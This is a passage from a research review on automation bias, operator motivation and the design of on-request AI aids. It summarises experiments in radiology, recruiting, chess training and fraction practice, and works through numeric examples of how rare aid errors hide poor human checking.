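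Students who had already seen the aid fail once were less likely to follow its wrong advice. Half of the 88 students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Only two of those 44 followed the later wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen the aid fail before. Most of that gap came from the short sessions, where none of the students who had seen a failure followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with six of the others. In the long sessions, the counts were two and three. Students in the long sessions who had seen a failure slowly regained their trust as the aid went back to being right, but they still opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% among the others.

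### Professionals and present-day AI

Among recent experiments on professionals, the one by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found the biggest effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so experience gave only partial protection.

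Other studies found milder effects. In a radiography experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong (9.6 among students). In a 2026 pilot study, *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a group of mostly nurses accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, though they trusted these less on average than the correct ones. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied rather little on AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that on an identification task, both US Military Academy cadets and members of the general public rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

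The difference may arise partly because both the radiography participants and the cadets gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, which may itself protect people from following it blindly. Researchers like this design because it gives a clean measure of automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathology, explains that the bias can be counted as the cases in which wrong output overturns an initially correct judgement, which leaves out mistakes the person would have made anyway. But an operator who sees the advice first never forms an initial judgement, so the measure can't capture the routine use that causes most concern.

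The choice of participants matters too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, who had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own work. Expert studies are scarce, though. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI when they should, and 20 of them used novices. Experiments on students and crowd workers probably overstate how readily professionals accept bad advice on a given day. But they last only a few hours, so they miss any effect of getting used to an aid over years.

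The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably.

People may not realise how little their checks achieve. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants completed programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective with no obvious symptom. When they missed these last defects, they were often highly confident. Many checked with generic tests that could not have exposed the problem, and some saw evidence of a defect but misread it. This resembles what happened to Manzey's students, except that the programmers also had to work out for themselves what to look at.

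Most of these experiments provide little evidence about rare errors, because researchers need plenty of wrong advice to measure how people respond to it. The suggestions given to the radiologists were wrong in 30% of the last 40 cases. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people advice on used-car prices that was wrong a quarter of the time. Users of an aid that was wrong this often would get annoyed and start checking its advice, or stop using it.

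### How rare errors hide poor checking

Suppose an aid is wrong once in 200 cases, and an operator sees 40 cases a day for 20 days a month. The operator gets 800 pieces of advice a month, and on average four are wrong. The table compares an operator who catches 80% of the wrong advice with one who catches 40%.

| | Catches 80% | Catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught per month | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Errors passed on per month | 0.8 | 2.4 |
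| Errors passed on per year | 9.6 | 28.8 |
| How often the operator sees the aid fail | 1 case in 250 | 1 case in 500 |

Halving the catch rate triples the errors passed on. The last row is more insidious because operators see only the errors they catch, so the less carefully they check, the more reliable the aid appears. Operators who have grown careless therefore see what looks like good evidence that it is safe to check less carefully.

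Some missed errors come to light later, when a patient returns or a program crashes, but often someone else deals with them. If the operator responsible heard about one in four, the careful operator would learn of a mistake about every five months and the careless one about every seven weeks, so both would go most months without hearing of any.

A supervisor would also struggle to judge how well an operator catches the aid's errors, even with a complete list of them. In a month with four wrong pieces of advice, an operator who normally catches 40% has about an 18% chance of catching at least three, and one who normally catches 80% has about the same chance of catching two or fewer. Telling the two apart reliably would take many months of records, unless the supervisor planted test cases.

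Checking less may also be reasonable. The careful operator makes 250 checks for every error caught. If each check takes two minutes, that is more than eight hours of work per error. Whether the work is worthwhile depends on how much harm the error would do. It is probably worthwhile to catch a missed cancer, but probably not to catch a mistyped invoice.

### Aided decisions are often better anyway

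People can check an aid badly and still make better decisions with it than without it. In Skitka's first experiment, students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, and students without it to 83.68. Students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the events where it was right, and about six fewer on the twelve where it was wrong or silent. Manzey's students correctly diagnosed nearly 100% of ordinary faults with an aid, compared with 91% by hand over the same period.

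Whether an aid helps overall depends on how often it is wrong. In the experiment reported in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, software cut prescribing errors by 58.8% when its alerts were correct and increased them by 86.6% when they were incorrect, compared with no software. Wrong advice did more harm per case than right advice did good, but an aid that is right 199 times in 200 would still prevent far more errors than it caused. If the gains and losses in the radiography figures held at any level of reliability, AI would need to be right in just over a quarter of cases to break even.

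Mishra and colleagues cite two meta-analyses. One found that AI assistance improves people's performance. The other, covering 106 experiments, found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. When the AI is the better one, people must be losing some of its accuracy by overruling good advice. Whether more scrutiny helps therefore depends on how well the operator can tell right advice from wrong.

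Suppose the operator in the earlier example gets one case in 20 wrong when working alone. That is 40 errors a month, compared with 2.4 when using the aid and checking it poorly. If the operator worked without the aid on half the cases to stay alert, that half would produce about 20 errors, and perfect checking on the other half would prevent only 1.2. Better checking can't justify working this way unless the operator is nearly as accurate as the aid, or the aid's mistakes are much more serious than the operator's. Otherwise, the justification has to be keeping the operator skilled enough to take over from the aid.

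### The evidence for avoiding routine use

To test the rule directly, researchers would give several groups the same aid, vary whether each group saw its advice on every case, half of cases or a tenth, and compare how much wrong advice each group caught. None of these experiments did that. Skitka compared an aid with no aid, and Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh varied how reliable the automation was. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested an AI that showed explanations only when the user's trust was low, but the AI still showed its prediction and confidence score every time.

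Manzey and colleagues came closest, because they varied how long the aid had worked well before it failed. This made no significant difference, as six of 44 students followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones and five of 44 did so after 20. Among students who had never seen the aid fail, the error was less common after the longer run (three of 22, against six of 22), though these numbers are too small to mean much. Twenty cases also don't represent routine use well, because the operator in the example would see that many in a morning.

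The idea that part-time automation might keep the benefits and reduce the drawbacks goes back at least to 1988, when Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues discussed it as adaptive automation in *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*. Short returns to manual work are one version of it. But part-time use is not necessarily safe. The Polish endoscopists had the aid for only about half of their patients, and their detection rate on the other half still fell, though the aid may not have been the cause.

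The experiments better support a different rule, that operators should see the aid fail. Students who had seen one wrong diagnosis checked more thoroughly for the rest of the session, and people whose automation varied in reliability noticed more of its failures. Using an aid less often gives operators fewer chances to learn what its mistakes look like. An operator who consulted it on every third case would get wrong advice about once every three weeks instead of once a week. The unaided cases could plausibly make up for this by keeping the operator in the habit of reading the evidence, but that is untested.

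Intermittent advice could also encourage omissions. Alberdi and colleagues cite Joachim Meyer's distinction between compliance, which is acting because of a warning, and reliance, which is not acting because there was no warning. When an aid gives advice on only some cases, an operator may assume that the others are fine. Such an aid needs to show whether it checked a case and found nothing or did not check it.

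## What aids do to motivation

The operators who switched their plant to manual when the managers were away at night wanted to do the work that automation had taken from them. Bainbridge didn't give their reasons, but she told the story to show how much skill matters to the person who has it. An aid can also make people less willing to do work they can do. A doctor who can recognise a growth may not search for one, and a pilot who can fly the approach may put off taking over in the hope that the automation recovers. More training won't help either of them, because they already have the skill.

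Bainbridge thought that operators also lost status when they were left with a boring but responsible job. Workers get much of their status, inside and outside work, from their skill. She observed that when a job had been reduced to monitoring, operators insisted on high pay as the last symbol of a status that the work no longer justified.

Automation doesn't always have this effect. In a preliminary 1979 study that Bainbridge cites, Ekkers and colleagues found that operators felt a greater sense of achievement where the process was easy to control, the interface was well designed and the activities were varied. Operators of controllable processes also reported less stress, whether they controlled them by hand or adequate automation did. These are only correlations, but they fit the two theories of motivation that researchers commonly apply to such jobs.

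### Two theories of motivation at work

Hackman and Oldham (1976), in *Motivation through the Design of Work*, proposed a model of when people are motivated by the work itself, and tested it on 658 employees. EBSCO's *Job characteristics theory* summarises its parts. Three features make a job feel meaningful: the variety of skills it uses, whether the worker completes a whole piece of work (task identity), and how much it matters to others (significance). A fourth, autonomy, makes workers feel responsible for the result, and a fifth, feedback, lets them know how well they did. Workers rate each feature from 1 to 7, and a formula combines the ratings:

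motivating potential = (variety + identity + significance) ÷ 3 × autonomy × feedback

Suppose an operator who watches an automated reactor rates the job 7 for significance and 2 for every other feature. The job's motivating potential score is about 15, while a job rated a middling 4 for every feature scores 64. This fits jobs that are responsible but boring, where high stakes can't make up for a lack of autonomy and feedback.

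An unprompted aid that recommends a decision in every case removes the variety that diagnosing provides and reduces autonomy, because the operator only reacts to proposals. It also weakens feedback, because a good outcome mostly reflects the aid's performance. If a job starts with 5 for every feature and variety, autonomy and feedback each drop to 4, Hackman and Oldham's motivating potential score falls from 125 to about 75. The exact numbers don't mean much, but small losses can add up to a large one. An on-request aid changes the job only when the operator asks. If the operator always asks, it has much the same effect as an unprompted one. Either kind could also raise the score, for example by taking over paperwork or by promptly telling operators whether their own decisions were right. Hackman and Oldham expected people to differ in how positively they respond to challenging work, so some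 operators may be content to monitor.

Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, holds that everyone has three needs: competence (being able to do things well), autonomy (choosing what to do) and relatedness (having worthwhile contact with other people). In *Practice With Less AI Makes Perfect*, Passalacqua and colleagues (2024) explain that people whose needs are met have more motivation of their own and depend less on outside pressure, such as a bonus for working without AI. This motivation can be intrinsic, which means doing a task because it is enjoyable, or identified, which means doing it because it seems meaningful. Passalacqua and colleagues cite evidence that identified motivation best predicts performance and sustained effort at work.

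Checking an aid's output probably depends on identified motivation, which means doing a task because you believe it matters. Hardly anyone enjoys comparing one correct diagnosis after another with the readings, and it is hard to keep believing that the checks matter when the aid is rarely wrong.

According to self-determination theory, unprompted advice threatens operators' autonomy because they don't choose when it comes. It also threatens their sense of competence because it may imply that they needed help. An aid that advises only on request avoids both problems, but operators who ask every time get no evidence that they can manage alone. Either kind of aid can also reduce relatedness if it replaces a conversation with a colleague.

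Passalacqua and colleagues tested part of the theory on 102 students, who learned to inspect snowshoes in a training factory in France. Each student inspected 30 snowshoes, six of them defective. One group worked without AI. In the second, an AI system decided whether each snowshoe was defective, and the students had to accept its decision. In the third, the AI suggested an answer and the student decided. All three groups then inspected another 30 snowshoes without AI. Full automation reduced the students' sense of autonomy, their motivation and how much they learned. Students who had received suggestions were more motivated and coped better without the AI.

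The two AI systems also differed in accuracy, though. The one that decided was always right, while the one that made suggestions missed one of the six defects, and the researchers told students how reliable it was. Students may have stayed motivated with the suggesting system because they knew it needed checking, rather than because they had the final say.

### When help arrives without a request

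*Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (Harari and Amir, 2025) directly compared requested and unrequested help in imagined situations. In the first experiment, 761 US workers read a scenario in which they were preparing a client presentation and either asked ChatGPT for help or were offered it unprompted. They then rated statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence". The average threat rating was 2.37 for requested help and 2.70 for unrequested help, a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. When the helper was a human colleague, the gap was three times as large (1.83 and 2.83).

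In a second experiment, with 571 workers, the average rating was 2.47 when the AI waited for a request, 2.93 when it offered help and asked permission to proceed, and 2.84 when it attached a draft without asking. Asking permission made no significant difference compared with going ahead, so designers shouldn't assume that an aid that keeps asking "Would you like a suggestion?" has the advantages of one that waits.

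Participants in both experiments read about a single offer of help. Someone who sees suggestions all day may stop taking them personally, or may get more annoyed. Harari and Amir also found that people who felt more threatened were less willing to accept the unrequested help, which would be a serious drawback if that help were a warning about an error.

### Going back to unaided work

Operators often take over straight after a period of aided work, so their motivation at that moment matters. Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and colleagues studied the switch from aided to unaided work in four experiments with about 3,500 people, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025. Braun (2025) describes the results in *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*, a report for Fortune. Participants did office tasks such as drafting an email or writing a performance review. Some used ChatGPT for the first task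 and worked alone on the second, while others did both alone. Those who had used ChatGPT reported an 11% fall in intrinsic motivation and a 20% rise in boredom.

The researchers believe people felt disconnected from their work because they were not fully in charge of the result. But people who go back to working alone are fully in charge again, so self-determination theory would predict some recovery. Contrast may be a better explanation, since writing an email from scratch could easily seem duller after ChatGPT has produced one in seconds. The researchers advise employers to rotate between AI-assisted and independent tasks. This would give employees unaided practice, but it would also repeat the switch that people found demotivating.

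Boredom doesn't necessarily make people give up. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) measured giving up directly, by counting how often people skipped a problem. In the first experiment, people worked on 15 fraction problems for a fixed payment. One group had an AI assistant in a sidebar for the first 12, then lost it without warning. On the last three problems, this group skipped 20% and solved 57%, while a control group that never had the assistant skipped 11% and solved 74%.

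That comparison was not quite fair. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying the AI's answers. In a second experiment, they selected people with a short pretest instead, which left 585 participants. The difference in skipping shrank (10% against 7%) and was no longer statistically significant, but the AI group still solved fewer problems (71% against 77%).

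The average hid differences in how people said they had used the assistant:

| Main use of the AI | People | Skipped afterwards | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for answers | 189 | 13% | 65% |
| Asked for hints or explanations | 82 | 5% | 76% |
| Did not use it | 37 | 7% | 89% |
| Control group, no AI | 277 | 7% | 77% |

Participants chose how to use the assistant, so these differences may reflect the kind of person who asks for answers rather than the effect of asking. The groups did about equally well on the pretest, but its three easy problems probably would not have shown who gives up on hard ones. The assistant helped only on request, and three in five people still used it mainly to get answers.

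A third experiment, on reading comprehension, produced a clearer overall difference. Among 168 participants, those who had lost the AI skipped 8% of the final questions, compared with 1% in the control group.

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people give up. People who get answers in seconds may come to expect tasks to be quick, which makes unaided work feel harder. They also miss the experience of struggling with a problem and solving it, so they don't find out what they can do. Another possibility is that they learned less. The researchers treat skipping as separate from ability because wrong answers carried no penalty, but someone who has practised less has more reason to think a problem is hopeless and skip it.

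The participants also faced no penalty for skipping a fraction problem, whereas a pilot whose automation has failed has strong reasons to persist. The results are therefore probably a better guide to how people approach routine unaided work and practice than to how they behave in an emergency.

### Better aids and less effort

People may also try less because they expect effort to achieve less. Dell'Acqua (2022) models this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. A correct decision is worth 1, and a person can either accept the aid's advice or spend effort C to work out the right answer. The effort is worthwhile only if the chance that the advice is wrong is greater than C.

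Suppose C is 0.2. If an aid has a 25% chance of being wrong in each case, the person does the work and gets everything right. If a better aid has a 15% chance, the person accepts its advice and gets 85% right. The better aid leads to worse decisions, even though the person behaves sensibly. This assumes that effort always produces the right answer. Dell'Acqua argues that the same tension exists when effort only improves accuracy, but it matters less if the person is much worse at the task than the aid.

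To test the model, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each. They had to select candidates for mathematical ability, which an international test of adult skills had measured. Some recruiters had no AI. The others had AI recommendations that were right always, about 85% of the time or about 75% of the time, and each recruiter knew how accurate theirs were. All could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The first 12 applications were for practice, and the main results come from the other 32.

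Recruiters with the 75% AI spent significantly longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, and followed its advice less often. They were also more accurate on a ten-point measure that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. The difference in how often their decisions were right was not significant. Most of the weaker AI's advantage came from more experienced recruiters.

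The study became well known, and the HBS AI Institute at Harvard, where Dell'Acqua is a postdoctoral fellow, counts it among its foundational research. Ethan Mollick wrote in *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with the better AI made worse decisions than those with weaker AI "or no AI at all". The comparison with no AI is wrong, because both imperfect systems improved accuracy on average.

In *Human-AI collaboration*, a critique of the experiment, Collins (2024) calculates from its results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one. The better AI alone would have been right about 85% of the time, so its users lost accuracy by overruling good advice and would have done better to put in even less effort. Collins concludes that simple prediction tasks like this one don't need recruiters at all.

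Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort. He points out that the recruiters' instructions gave different percentages for the two AIs and also described the better one as performing "very well" and the weaker one as performing "well". These words may have influenced people more than the numbers did. If so, a designer could encourage checking by describing an aid more cautiously, without making the aid itself worse.

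### When aids improve motivation

People are glad to lose much of the work they hand over to an aid. *Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation*, a literature review, notes that AI can leave more time for creative thinking by reducing the time spent on formatting, searching and documentation. But AI can also lead employers to expect more output and to monitor people more closely. According to the review, the effect on motivation depends partly on whether workers can decide how to use the AI.

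Aids may also build confidence. *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* cites reviews and experiments in which generative AI increased students' motivation, and *Unlocking human potential in the AI Age* links working with AI to greater engagement, partly through people finding their work more meaningful and feeling more confident in their creativity. These findings are compatible with Wu and Liu's, because someone can enjoy working with an aid and then find it harder to work without one. Satisfaction during aided work is therefore a poor measure of success for a designer who wants people to stay ready to take over.

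Motivation seems to depend more on what the person still does than on whether they have an aid. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, Hosanagar and Ahn (2026) asked 285 students to write a 1,000-word story alone on one day and another with ChatGPT the next. One group could only approve or reject what the AI produced, from the first idea to the final edit. A second group came up with the idea and outline before the AI wrote the story, and a third worked with the AI at every stage.

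Students who could only approve or reject the AI's work were less satisfied than those in the other two groups and expressed less pride in their stories. Their average rating of the process's flexibility fell from 5.10 out of 7 on the first day to 4.31 on the second, while the other groups showed no comparable fall. Total writing time was similar in all three groups. However, Hosanagar and Ahn found no significant difference between the groups in how much satisfaction had changed since the first day, which weakens the evidence on satisfaction.

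If the result holds, people can stay interested without doing everything themselves. The students who only planned their stories were about as satisfied as those who worked on every stage. By analogy, a doctor might stay more engaged by forming a diagnosis and leaving the AI to write it up than by approving the AI's diagnoses. Writing a story is more personal than most professional decisions, though. Hosanagar and Ahn also think approving the AI's output may suit routine work that gives little satisfaction anyway.

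### Minutes and months

All these experiments were short. Liu's participants worked for about 15 minutes and faced the test problems right after losing the AI, and Dell'Acqua hired the recruiters for an hour. Even a loss of motivation lasting only minutes could matter in a takeover, because the operator may have to act within those minutes. It would matter less for unaided practice, which an employer could schedule for a different day.

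Over months, the loss of motivation could grow or disappear. Liu and colleagues suggest that every use of an aid makes unaided work feel harder and the next use more tempting. But people might get used to switching between aided and unaided work, so that an unaided task no longer seems unusually dull. The loss of status that Bainbridge described would probably take years, so an experiment lasting an afternoon could not detect it.

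Studies of doctors at work last longer but don't measure motivation. The Polish researchers suspected that endoscopists had become less motivated within three months of getting an aid, but their only evidence was detection rates. At the Japanese hospital, unaided detection did not decline over three years, which is some evidence against a steady loss of effort.

Researchers could separate temporary from lasting effects by giving an aid to randomly chosen workers for several months and measuring how hard they try on unaided cases, both right after using the aid and several days later. If the workers try less only right after using it, the likely cause is contrast with the aided work, and a short break might restore their effort. If they still try less days later, they have probably lost interest in the work itself.

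## Aids that wait to be asked

Many of the problems so far arise because advice arrives on every case, whether or not the operator wants it. An on-request aid shows nothing until the operator asks. Suppose a doctor has a patient with a fever and a rash, and a diagnostic aid that opens only when the doctor clicks on it. If all goes well, the consultation runs like this:

1. The doctor examines the patient and reads the record, with no suggestion on the screen.
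2. The doctor attempts a diagnosis, say a reaction to a new antibiotic.
3. The doctor judges whether that is good enough, given how sure they feel, how much harm a mistake would do and how much time there is.
4. If it isn't, the doctor asks for help, which could mean a list of other conditions that fit, a check of the antibiotic theory, or simply a diagnosis.
5. The aid replies.
6. The doctor compares the reply with the first diagnosis and decides.

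Designers hope that if an aid waits to be asked, doctors will attempt a diagnosis first, keep control over their work and choose consciously when to use the aid. The attempt gives doctors practice in recalling diseases and choosing between them. It also gives them an answer to compare with the aid's, which may make wrong advice easier to resist. Control matters for motivation, since the office workers in Harari and Amir's experiments found help less threatening when they had requested it. Having to decide whether each patient warrants a second opinion should keep doctors from using the aid out of routine.

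The button only gives the doctor control over when to use the aid. The doctor can still click it as soon as the patient walks in, and clicking out of habit involves little real choice.

### User-started and system-started help

An on-request aid helps when the user clicks a button or types a question. An unprompted aid starts the help itself, for example on every case, after each error, or when the user seems stuck. An aid that pops up with the question "Would you like a suggestion?" is unprompted, even though the user can refuse.

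People who ask for help control when it comes, but not necessarily how much or what kind they get. While building an assistant for an experiment, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, found that language models tend to give the complete answer even when nobody has asked for it. Jin, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *HelpCoach*, measured the same tendency in a chatbot for programming students. When a student asked for a particular kind of help, such as a hint or an example, about two-thirds of the replies also included other kinds.

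Researchers who study help-seeking distinguish instrumental requests, in which people ask for just enough help to continue working on a problem, from executive requests, in which they ask to have it solved for them. A button that reveals the answer allows only executive requests. A chat window allows both, provided that the user can phrase an instrumental request and the system gives only the help requested.

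### Early evidence in favour

In 2010, the computer scientists Razzaq and Heffernan compared tutoring software that gave students a hint after every error with software that waited for them to ask. Students learned reliably more when they had to ask, even though many students don't know when to ask and some would rather guess than read a hint. The benefit was clearest among those who tended to ask for a lot of hints.

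Razzaq and Heffernan's result compares two ways of starting similar help. One plausible explanation is that a student who makes an error has often noticed it and is about to fix it, so an automatic hint interrupts, whereas a student who asks for a hint wants to read it. But giving a hint after every error is a crude rule. In some later tutoring experiments, software that predicted when students needed help and gave hints at those moments did better than software that waited to be asked. The result therefore supports requested help over badly timed automatic help, but not over all automatic help.

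*To Trust or to Think*, a 2021 paper by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, is the usual reference on adults making decisions with AI advice. It concerns "cognitive forcing", which means designing an aid so that people have to think before they take its advice. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that on-demand help can do this and reduce over-reliance. That supports making people ask for help as a protection against wrong advice, but an operator could get better at rejecting bad suggestions without learning to work better alone.

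Asking for help can also become a habit. Habits take time to form, so early results from a request button may look better than later ones.

### The chess experiment

A 12-week experiment in chess clubs provides the strongest evidence against leaving requests entirely to the user (Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani, 2025, *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning*). According to Glessmer (2026, *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*), it involved 216 club members who had trained for at least a year, about half of them aged 18 or under. They practised at home on a special platform, with reminders from their coaches and bonuses of up to $150.

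*AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the researchers' own account, describes the help each group received. Everyone played against a chess engine adjusted to their level. When a position had an important best move, the platform alerted the player without revealing the move. After the player moved, the platform either confirmed that they had found it or showed them what they had missed and explained why it mattered. One randomly chosen group received only this automatic help. The other group also had a button they could press at any time to see the best move, the idea behind it and a suggested continuation.

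After 12 weeks, players without the button had improved by 64% and players with it by 30%. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that the gap remained when the researchers tested the players again some weeks later.

In INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, Poulidis writes that players' requests for help rose from about five a game in the first week to 11 by the twelfth. That is one request every three or four moves in a game of about 40 moves. Players who could request help did better in training games at first, and the others took weeks to catch up, so a coach who watched only those games would have had no reason to worry.

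The button seems to have reduced learning most when players asked about positions that were difficult but solvable for them, where working out the move would have taught them something. Asking about very easy or far too hard positions made little difference. Players chose when to ask, so this pattern is less certain than the comparison between the two groups, but it is plausible.

Players with the button also played 24% fewer training games. Many said using it made them feel they had accomplished less. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, playing fewer would have cut the gain from 64% to about 49%. The actual gain was 30%, so by this rough estimate a little over half of the gap came from what players did during the games.

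The players knew that they were overusing the button. One told the researchers that "using the option won't win me games against humans later on". When asked what kind of training they would choose in future, 40% of the players with the button chose a version with no tips, the most popular option. Glessmer reads this as a wish to avoid temptation. That seems likely, although some of these players may have disliked tips, including the automatic ones.

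Stronger players overused the button too. The researchers took the hours a week that players had spent on chess before the experiment as a sign of motivation. Having the button reduced learning much less for players with more hours, but they still learned less than similar players without it.

### What the chess result means for operators

The two groups differed both in who started the help and in what the help contained. The button gave players the answer, while the automatic alerts left them to find it. The result therefore doesn't prove that the system should decide when people get help. A button that only prompted players to look harder at the position might have done no harm. The experiment is good evidence against adding answers on request to a well-designed set of automatic tips, but it doesn't contradict Razzaq and Heffernan, who compared requested hints with unrequested ones.

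The study also concerns slower learning rather than loss of skill. Both groups improved more than club members who did not take part, though volunteers for a 12-week course were probably keener to begin with. An experienced operator with a request button might keep existing skills well enough but learn less from new kinds of case.

In other respects, operators may be more tempted to ask for help than the chess players were. The players were mainly practising to improve, and they had little to lose by getting a move wrong. A doctor's main job is to treat the patient, so asking about a difficult case is often right, even if the doctor learns less from it. Glessmer suggests, however, that chess makes AI help unusually hard to resist, because the engine gives a clearly correct answer and the reward is a win. An aid that offers only points to consider leaves the user with work to do after asking.

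Holding back is hard partly because people decide one case at a time. A chess engine is almost never wrong at club level, so a player in Dell'Acqua's model, who weighs effort against the chance of bad advice, would always press the button. The only reason not to is to build skill for later, but a single position adds almost nothing to that skill, so the harm becomes clear only over hundreds of requests. Hamsa Bastani compares the button to a jar of cookies in the kitchen cabinet. It is probably easier to follow a rule set in advance, such as no requests in the first ten minutes of a game, than to resist on every move.

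### Charging for requests

If people ask for help too often because asking is easy, a designer could attach a penalty to each request. Wu and colleagues tested this with logic puzzles. Participants had to put six objects in order using five clues, and earned a point for each puzzle they solved. They worked without help for eight minutes, then had 20 minutes in which some could click for AI help, which revealed the position of one object at random. They then did another eight minutes without help. Of the 124 people in the final sample, 42 had no AI, 43 lost 0.1 points per request and 39 lost 0.18.

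The difference in price was large relative to the reward, though a point was worth only 15 cents. The sixth position follows from the other five, so buying a whole solution cost half a point in the cheap group and nine-tenths of a point in the expensive one.

People in the cheap group made twice as many requests on average (6.67 compared with 3.33). The number of requests varied so much from person to person that this difference was significant only by a lenient statistical test (one-sided, at the 10% level). About 40% of the people who could make requests never did.

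The price may also have affected learning. From the first to the last phase, people without AI improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects a minute, the expensive group by 1.66 and the cheap group by 1.32. This order is consistent with cheap help reducing practice, but the difference between the cheap group and the group without AI was again statistically significant only under the lenient test. In the last phase, all three groups were equally accurate, but the cheap group took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had never had AI.

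Wu and colleagues also measured the share of time that each person spent on a puzzle before making the first request. People who worked alone for longer improved more, but the number of requests was unrelated to improvement once the researchers allowed for initial ability. An extra minute of independent work during the 20-minute phase was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy later and 2.5% faster answers. The correlation is weak, and people who wait longer before asking may be more diligent in other ways. Still, it supports the idea that the attempt before the request matters more than the request itself. If that is right, a price per request is poorly targeted, because someone who has been stuck for three minutes pays the same as someone who hasn't read the clues.

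### Showing people how they use the aid

Maier and colleagues compared setting a price with telling people what their requests meant for their own practice. In August 2026, 704 adults in the UK practised ten fraction problems and then did six more without help. Four of the five groups practised with an AI assistant that gave guidance by default and the complete answer only when explicitly asked.

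One group received feedback after each practice problem. A language model read the person's chat and wrote a short note on how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice and what to notice about their understanding on the next problem. The note did not include advice on how much help to request. Another group earned points according to how much help they used: 10 for a correct answer reached alone or with guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result and 1 if they had asked for the complete answer. A third group received both feedback and points.

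| Group | Used the assistant at least once | Practice problems with a request for the full answer | Correct without help afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 65% |
| Assistant only | 69% | 18% | 62% |
| Feedback | 67% | 13% | 67% |
| Points | 61% | 15% | 58% |
| Feedback and points | 53% | 10% | 64% |

Feedback roughly halved the odds that a person would request the full answer to a problem (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of solving a later problem alone (1.51). The changes were more modest in percentage terms, with the groups combined: requests for full answers fell from about 16% of problems to 12%, and unaided scores rose from about 60% to 66%.

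Both effects are uncertain. Maier and colleagues used one-sided tests, which is legitimate because they had predicted the direction of the effects in advance, but two-sided tests would have narrowly missed significance for both. The 95% confidence intervals (0.22 to 1.00 and 0.98 to 2.33) only just reach 1, the point of no effect. People with feedback also did about as well as people who had never had the assistant, so feedback may have prevented a small loss without adding anything.

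Feedback seems to have worked mainly by making people less likely to ask for full answers on consecutive problems. About as many people asked for at least one full answer with feedback as without it. But after asking for one, people with feedback asked again on the next problem 56% of the time, compared with 70% for people without it. This is encouraging because the trouble in the chess experiment was a gradual rise in requests rather than the first one.

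The points made people less likely to use the assistant, but did not significantly reduce requests for full answers or improve later scores, which were if anything lower. Maier and colleagues suggest that the points discouraged asking in general without helping people judge when help was useful or how much they needed. The points had no cash value, so a stronger incentive might have worked better. Still, together with the logic puzzles, this suggests that charging for help can reduce how often people ask without improving their judgment about what help they need.

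The assistant by itself did not significantly harm later scores. Maier and colleagues think this may be because people had to ask explicitly for an answer, and fewer than 40% of the assistant-only group did. In Liu and colleagues' similar experiment, most participants used the AI mainly to get answers. Having to ask may well discourage people from taking the whole answer, but Maier and colleagues' experiment can't confirm that it protects skill, because its estimate of the assistant's effect on later scores is too imprecise to rule out a loss as large as the one Liu and colleagues found.

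Maier and colleagues suggest that ordinary assistants could give similar feedback. After solving a student's fifth calculus problem of the week, for example, an assistant could point out which step it had been doing for them and offer practice on it. Over months, such notes could become as easy to ignore as the "Verify" reminders in Skitka's experiment. The test came straight after a short practice session, so there is no evidence yet about how long the benefit lasts.

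### Helping people ask better questions

Some people ask for too much help because they don't know how to ask for less. When Jin and colleagues studied 44 undergraduates using a programming chatbot, fewer than a quarter of the students' questions specified both the topic and the kind of help they wanted. A student who types "I don't know how to do that" specifies neither, so the chatbot may well reply with a full solution.

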